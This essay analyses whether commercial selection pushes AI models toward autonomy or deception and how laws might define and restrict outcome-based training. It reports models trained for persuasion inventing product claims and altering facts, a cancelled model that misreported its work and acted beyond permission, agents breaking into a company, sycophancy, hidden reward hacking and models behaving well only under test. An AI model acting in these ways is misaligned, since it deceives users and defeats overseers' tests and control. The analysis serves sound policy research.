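Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions are minimal, and a process can meet them while differing greatly from evolution in the wild. Engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, redesign a system in one large step, and borrow ideas from rival products. Boudry and Friederich compare this process to domestication, in which animals also compete to reproduce but breeders can favour the docile ones.

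The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less reassured. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objection that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability and that this, unlike breeding cattle for better milk, may itself make the systems harder to control. They also argue that even if a developer selects for docility, platforms that use the model may then select for engagement or for evading filters.

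Boudry replies that these platforms are also breeders, with their own purposes. The result may harm people, as addictive cigarettes do, but he blames the sellers' intentions rather than blind evolution. He also points out that chess programs far surpass grandmasters but have not become harder to control. That comparison is only mildly reassuring, because a chess program can affect only the game, while an agent may have access to a company's files and accounts.

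For a restriction on rewards, whether the breeder knows which trait they are selecting matters more than the label. Somebody who breeds poodles for fluffiness can see how fluffy they are, but a company that continues its best-selling assistant may not know why it sells. If it sells because it hides its failures, the company has accidentally selected for hiding failures. A person makes the choice, but without the kind of judgement that view three requires.

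### Training models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether models become less honest when they learn to win customers, votes or attention. A model wrote competing sales pitches for an electronic product, statements for a political candidate, or social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the messages the majority chose and the reasoning that had led to them. In one version, the model also learned to predict the comments.

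They used two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with its untrained original. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. For the version that also predicted comments, some of the results were:

| Task and model | Share of contests won after training | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
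| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

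GPT-4o's repeated checks consistently showed the largest rise, in disinformation on social media, but not the rise in Llama's misleading sales claims. GPT-4o flagged such claims in 1.76% to 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, depending on the run. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

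The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by details such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims and populist language still increased on average, but disinformation in the election task didn't.

Dishonesty can explain only a small part of the gains. Even if every extra misleading pitch turned an even contest into a certain win, the rise in Llama's misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60% would account for only 0.16 of the 5.9 percentage points it gained in its share of wins. On the same assumption, the extra disinformation in Qwen's social media posts would account for about 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading while hardly selling better. Dishonesty may therefore have been mostly a by-product of learning a persuasive style.

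The persuasive style worked on human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But customers who buy the watch eventually find out whether its case is silicone, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise invented claims.

This experiment trained models directly on the audience's choices, one message at a time. Commercial selection compares whole products, so a change in a few messages per hundred would be much harder to detect. Someone could combine the two by using sales to decide which messages the next model learns from. El and Zou found few barriers to this. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election data, but they report no similar limits on training for sales or engagement.

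### A model users wanted back and a model OpenAI cancelled

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested because they missed the older model's warmth. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, though the model had become notorious for flattery in April. Customers were asking for a trait they could recognise, and the company could see that some would pay for it.

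Their demand kept an old model in use, but it would affect later models only if OpenAI made GPT-5's successors more like GPT-4o. OpenAI had some reason to do this, since the head of ChatGPT told staff that October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. But a manager who deliberately makes the next model warmer is responding to a trait that people have identified, and can decide how warm to make it.

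In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, although the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was better at finishing demanding tasks without help. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays an interview in the *Wall Street Journal*. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

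Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up at obstacles. The new model had improved on "laziness" but become worse at staying within its limits. Gwern and Hendrycks would expect a market for autonomous workers to favour roughly this combination, though we can't tell whether commercial pressure produced it.

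The cancellation is good evidence for Boudry's view that developers select against bad behaviour. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. But Reporter.gr calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing.

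Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hopes to reuse the cancelled model's base model for future GPT-6 models and is investigating what caused the problems. A new round of post-training may remove the faults if they came from post-training, but future models could have the same faults if they came from the base model. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new release date when it confirmed the cancellation.

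### How strong is the pressure?

Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Developers have produced far fewer generations than that. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. Even at three models a month, a thousand releases would take almost 28 years, and models released together are more like siblings than successive generations.

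If a company instead has six real generations a year and chooses among five candidates each time, those choices convey at most 14 bits a year by the measure used under view two. Hendrycks expects generations to become much shorter once AI systems build their successors. But if a new generation appeared every hour, customers couldn't respond to each one, so the choice would depend less on sales and more on automated tests.

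Revenue is also a poor guide to any single trait. Suppose five assistants compete, and each has a 50% chance of having the habit of taking risky steps without asking. Price, marketing and other differences make their revenues vary with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. If the habit raises revenue by 2% of the average, the best seller will have it about 52% of the time. If every company copied the best seller, whether the habit spread or disappeared would be almost entirely chance. But if the habit raises revenue by 30% of the average, the best seller will have it about 76% of the time.

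Commercial selection is most likely to have large effects on traits that customers notice, such as speed, price, a friendly manner or the ability to finish a job without help. Rivals can also notice these traits and copy them on purpose, without inheriting any weights or data. Customers are much less likely to notice that an assistant searched for hidden tests, so this habit can increase sales only indirectly, through benchmark scores or fixes that appear to work.

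Commercial selection is therefore probably strong enough to make models more autonomous and more pleasant, but too weak to favor a hidden scheme specifically. Hidden habits could still spread along with a successful product, especially if they helped the product act autonomously.

### Data that would settle the question

A company could measure whether a trait earns money by randomly assigning customers to two versions of an assistant, sold at the same price. One version would ask permission before risky steps, and the other would go ahead without asking. With 10,000 customers in each group and about 80% of them renewing, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 percentage points, so the test would probably detect a gap of two points. The company should also record damage and complaints for at least six months, since customers may like the second version until it deletes some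 of their data.

A second experiment could test how a habit passes from one model to its successors. Researchers would give an assistant a harmless habit, such as always naming temporary files after birds, and build four successors. Each would inherit one thing from the assistant: its weights, its stored patches, the scoring model trained on its work, or its training environment. If only the successor with the assistant's weights kept the habit, starting from a new base model would remove it. If the patches alone could pass it on, the company would also have to check or replace its old data.

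Finally, researchers would need records from many developers on every candidate model, including those never released. Each record should give the model's results on tests of honesty and permission, its revenue if it reached the market, and what later models took from it. With 40 product generations, researchers could reliably detect a correlation between a trait and the number of successors only if it was about 0.43 or higher. Detecting a correlation of about 0.14 would take 400 generations, so companies would probably have to pool their records.

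With these records, researchers could estimate both terms of the Price equation. Suppose sales favoured assistants that act without asking permission. If engineers reduced this habit in each new generation by more than selection increased it, Boudry's comparison with domestication would fit. If the habit kept spreading despite their corrections, Hendrycks's account would fit better, at least for that trait.

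## Defining outcome-based training to cover indirect channels

Suppose a legislature adopts the restriction on reward type, banning rewards calculated from the results of a model's actions. The coding company stops using such rewards, but it still runs tests on 100,000 stored attempts, deletes the ones that failed and trains the next assistant to imitate the rest. This teaches the assistant much the same things as the banned rewards would have, but the company has obeyed the law because it gave no attempt a reward.

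The legislature tries again and forbids developers to let results influence which model they release. A month later, the company's testers find that a new assistant deletes customers' files in 3% of long tasks. Taken literally, the new law makes it illegal for the company to reject the assistant because of this safety test, since a result would then have influenced which model it releases.

The drafters therefore want a definition that covers the filtered data but not the safety test. This is awkward because both involve running a model, looking at what it did and throwing away the failures.

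### Technical wording

Researchers who propose training on approval have already had to write such rules. Byrnes summarizes Karnofsky's as "never propagate training signals through a sequence in which real-world actions are taken".

A rule that only bans carrying credit from later steps back to earlier ones leaves a gap. When a model learns to imitate a successful code repair, no calculation carries credit between steps, but the early steps are in the training data only because the code passed at the end. Karnofsky's version closes this gap by also requiring that all training signals come from auditors' scores for proposals that nobody has carried out yet.

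The law would also have to define a step. Otherwise the company could call a whole repair one step and score it at the end. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the model receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on, so the assistant would start a new step each time a command returned output. They also advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately. That advice is sensible, but it would be hard to enforce because the right size depends on who is evaluating.

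### What existing laws count as training

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, so lawmakers have had to decide which computing counts. A drafter could borrow the wording of these laws to define outcome-based training, although they don't restrict the type of reward.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a narrow and a broad test for which computing counts. Under the narrow test, used for ordinary general-purpose models, developers count only computing "directly contributing to parameter updates". Under the broad test, used to decide whether a model has systemic risk, they generally count all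 computing that contributed to its capabilities. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing used to generate all 100 counts under the broad test. Under the narrow test, the coding company would probably count only its training on the patches that passed, not the computing used to produce and sort the patches.

Under the broad test, developers may exclude "purely diagnostic processes" such as evaluations, and computing that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as an experiment that leads to a better training technique. The exclusion for human lessons is close to view three. It would cover an engineer who reads failed attempts and thinks of a remedy, but probably not a team of AI agents that tries 150 training methods and keeps the best, because the agents could do that without any human learning anything.

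It is less clear how the exclusion for evaluations applies to the 20,000 attempts the company used to compare forty checkpoints. They look like an evaluation, but they aren't purely diagnostic if the company uses them to pick a better model.

Developers may also leave out the computing used to train a reward model or a teacher model for distillation. In a restriction on rewards, the same exclusions would be serious loopholes. A company could train its approval model on records of which steps had led to fixed bugs, or copy the behaviour of a model trained on outcome rewards for months, and neither would count as outcome-based training.

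The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, which is reasonable for a threshold on quantity. A restriction on the kind of training can't be that lenient, because one round of filtering can restore the long horizon that approval training removed. The guidelines also don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Training on filtered patches or user ratings counts toward it, whatever the developer calls the signal. Choosing among finished checkpoints doesn't obviously count, because it doesn't modify the model.

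Developers must also publish a new report before they release a "substantially modified" version of a model. The largest developers must explain how they decide which changes are substantial, but the decision is theirs. Letting developers decide would work poorly for a restriction on rewards, because a company could call another batch of filtered patches a small change.

An earlier California bill used a much broader definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defined a "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including giving it tools or data or combining it with other software. That would cover both the assistant's best-of-twenty search, which combines the model with a program that runs tests, and a customer connecting the assistant to a spreadsheet.

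Lawmakers could also restrict the kind of system that developers may build, regardless of how it is trained. Michael Cohen of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) and colleagues proposed this in the journal *Science*, and CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) summarises their proposal. It covers long-term planning agents (LTPAs), advanced systems that can think and act strategically over extended periods. They write that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", and they want strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

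This covers every indirect channel because it applies however the planning arose, even if view four is right and planning arises whatever the reward. But a regulator would have to recognise such an agent, and CHAI points out that testing whether a system would try to escape human control might give it the opportunity. Controls on resources avoid that test, but regulators would again have to decide what to count. Computing used in training may be the wrong measure, since a system can gain abilities from computing at run time. For that reason, *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents by how far they operate on their own.

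### Three illustrative definitions

These definitions are illustrations, not wording from any law. In all of them, a "measured result" is a measurement that could have been different if the same action had turned out differently. This test distinguishes an outcome from an approval when a user rates an answer.

- By algorithm: outcome-based training means using measured results to set how much each attempt, or each trial change to the weights, counts in training. Leaving an attempt out because of its result gives it a weight of zero, which is included.
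- By function: outcome-based training means any procedure in which measured results decide, without a person's judgement, which weights, training data or settings the developer keeps.
- By incentive: outcome-based training means any procedure that makes a developer more likely to keep, reinforce or use a model's behaviour if that behaviour influenced a measured result.

Here is how they apply to eight things the coding company might do:

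| Case | By algorithm | By function | By incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the checkpoint with the best benchmark score | No | Yes, if the top score wins automatically | Yes |
| Train on thumbs-up ratings | Only if users rate after seeing the result | Only if users rate after seeing the result | Only if users rate after seeing the result |
| Keep the version with better retention in an A/B test | No | Yes, if the better figure wins automatically | Yes |
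| Fine-tune on attempts that passed tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Show the user the best of twenty patches | No | No, unless the company stores the winner for training | Yes |
| Train on the outputs of an outcome-trained model | No | No | No |
| Have an engineer diagnose a failure and fix it | No | No | Yes, if a hidden failure would have survived |
| Reject a model that failed a safety test | No | Yes, if failing means automatic rejection | Yes |

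### Where the definitions go wrong

Distillation escapes all three because the results shaped the teacher before the student's training began. The student can't influence tests that have already ended, and the company may not have measured anything. A legislature could add a clause that counts a model as outcome-trained if it learned from the outputs of an outcome-trained model. But the web already contains so much text by such models that the clause could cover almost any model that learns from recent web pages. The Commission leaves public synthetic data out of its count because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. The clause could instead cover only outputs that a developer deliberately collects from a known model, but a supplier might then publish its dataset so that customers could treat it as ordinary public text.

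The definition by algorithm is the easiest to apply but has another loophole. The company could train forty copies on approval, pick the one that fixes the most bugs, make forty new copies of it and repeat the process twenty times. No result determines how much an attempt counts, yet the assistant could gradually pick up any habit that helps a little at each stage. The drafters could close this loophole by extending the definition to cover any choice of starting weights that depends on measured results. Choosing a copy once, at the end of training, would still be legal, which supporters of view two would consider about right.

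The definition by function depends on the words "without a person's judgement". A manager who has picked the top-scoring checkpoint for release 50 times out of 50 may have read the evidence each time and agreed with the score, or may never have looked at it. The definition treats these cases differently, but the release records would look the same. The definition also has a perverse effect on safety testing, because a company with a fixed rule against shipping any model that fails a certain test counts as letting a result decide automatically, while a company that lets an executive overrule the test does not.

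The definition by incentive covers the most cases, including the engineer's. Farquhar and colleagues call the engineer's method patching. Developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer favours that behaviour, which the paper says is how they deal with most reward hacking today. Patching works only on behaviour that somebody detects. If the assistant has two bad habits and one leaves no trace in the records, the engineer removes the visible habit and leaves the hidden one. This creates an incentive to hide bad behaviour, even though the engineer did everything right.

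Such a definition would also ban approval rewards if it applied to every score and not only to measured results, because in Farquhar and colleagues' analysis of incentives, a model trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence its approval. The drafters would therefore have to rely entirely on the distinction between approval and results, and a thumbs-up alone doesn't show which of the two it reflects. The company would have to record whether the code had run before the user rated it, and train only on ratings given before the code ran. Those ratings would be legal, but the company would lose the ratings from users who had checked whether the code worked.

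SB 53 lists criteria that are useful for comparing definitions. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's main terms, it must consider whether developers can tell early that the law applies to them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The definition by algorithm does well on the first two criteria because a company can check its training plan before training starts, but outsiders would need the training code and the history of the data to verify the answer. Under the definition by function, they would also need to know how people made decisions. The definition by incentive does worst because someone must work out everything a model could influence, and the answer may change when the model gets a new tool.

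### Limiting candidates and rounds

A legislature that preferred one of the broader definitions could add conditions to keep ordinary development legal. For example, it might let a company use real-world results to choose among at most ten candidates per release, twice a year. These choices could convey at most 6.6 bits a year by the measure used under view two.

The cap would have to count every candidate the company tried, including those it discarded, just as the Commission counts all 100 samples when a developer keeps ten. It would also have to cover the company's subsidiaries. SB 53 combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates to decide whether the developer is large, and the cap could combine their candidates in the same way.

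The company could still avoid the cap by searching with smaller models. It might train 1,000 tiny assistants with different settings, find the settings that fix the most bugs, and use those settings to train one large assistant, which would be the only candidate for release. If the law counted the tiny assistants too, it would restrict much ordinary research. If it counted every evaluation, it would restrict safety testing, because a company that had used up its allowance couldn't legally evaluate another model. A cap also wouldn't address traits that are already common.

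### Requiring a human explanation

The law could instead let the company keep a change that raised a score only if a person had explained, before the results came in, why it would work. This would make view three a legal requirement. The explanation also came before the results in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

A sincere explanation can still be wrong. The engineers who raised the assistant's step limit had a good reason, but it accounted for only half of the gain. Punishing them for this would be harsh. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A similar exemption for explanations would protect these engineers, and would also leave the change in place.

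A further problem arises if AI systems write the explanations for people to sign. In an example from Byrnes, an AI designing a laser sensor reports that it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit on laser pulses, and proposes buying a safety standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. If training favours the proposals auditors like best, Byrnes expects the explanations to become more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false wherever auditors can't check them. An AI that tunes training environments and has to justify each change would pose much the same problem. The requirement would probably work best for a few large changes that a person has time to investigate.

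### Keeping records of comparisons

Records are less intrusive. The company would log every comparison it made between models, datasets or settings, with the scores, the number of candidates and the reason for the choice. An auditor would then read a sample. Suppose the log has 1,000 entries, and the stated reason doesn't match the change in 50 of them. An auditor who read 50 entries at random would have about a 93% chance of seeing at least one mismatch, and could then ask for more entries.

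Companies would object that such a log reveals their methods. SB 53 partly addresses this. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the complete version for five years. An inspector could read the complete log even if rivals and the public couldn't.

The more serious objection is that an auditor can't sample a comparison that nobody logged. An engineer who glances at two scores and drops one idea has chosen by results, and no reasonable law could require a record of that. Automated searches are easier to log because the software can write the entries itself, although a company running thousands of agents would produce far more entries than people could read. A log would help a regulator enforce a cap or a requirement to explain, and it would provide evidence about which channels matter, but on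 its own it wouldn't limit how often the company could choose by results.

### Exempting safety tests

Any broad rule needs an exemption for rejecting unsafe models, because without one it would conflict with existing law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they review their risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model", which makes little sense if they aren't allowed to act on what they find.

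An exemption for "safety tests" alone would be easy to abuse. The company could call its hidden coding tests a reliability check, reject 39 checkpoints for being less reliable than the best one, and release the fortieth. This would be the same as using the tests to choose the best checkpoint. The exemption would have to let the company refuse a model without letting it rank the others.

One way to do this is to let a developer reject any model for any safety reason, but restrict how it picks the replacement. Suppose the developer tests its forty checkpoints in random order and releases the first one that passes. When 80% of the checkpoints would pass, this procedure conveys at most about 0.3 bits of information about the test. When only one in forty would pass, it conveys up to 5.3 bits, as much as picking the top scorer, but then the developer has a good reason to be selective. The drawback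 is that the developer would often release a checkpoint that it knew, or could easily have found out, was worse at programming than another that had also passed.

This version has the advantage of not requiring a written pass mark. In April 2025, some testers felt that GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off, but they had no score for sycophancy. A law that protected only formal tests wouldn't have protected a decision to listen to those testers.

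How the company handles a rejected model matters more than how it picks the next one. MacDermott's argument under view two implies that a test stays informative if the company discards the models that fail, but loses much of its value if the company retrains them until they pass.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. Developers shouldn't train against a weak monitor if a disguised failure would be unacceptable, just as doctors shouldn't use a weak antibiotic if a resistant infection would be. They add that gradient descent generally makes better use of data than evolutionary selection. Rejecting a few whole models should therefore produce resistance much more slowly than training on the test would.

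The exemption should therefore cover discarding a model but not adjusting it repeatedly until it passes. Developers will resist this, because they normally alternate between training and testing, and a large model is expensive to replace. The line between discarding and adjusting is also unclear. If OpenAI reuses the base model of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it could be starting afresh or trying again to pass the test with the same faulty model, depending on where the fault arose. A law could require the developer to find the source of the fault, or to check the new version with a test that wasn't used in the repair.

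Even a well-drafted exemption works only if the tests are reliable. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, the company will release it in good faith. Cohen and colleagues' proposal is meant for systems that nobody can test safely. They would rather stop developers from building such systems than rely on anyone to reject them afterwards.
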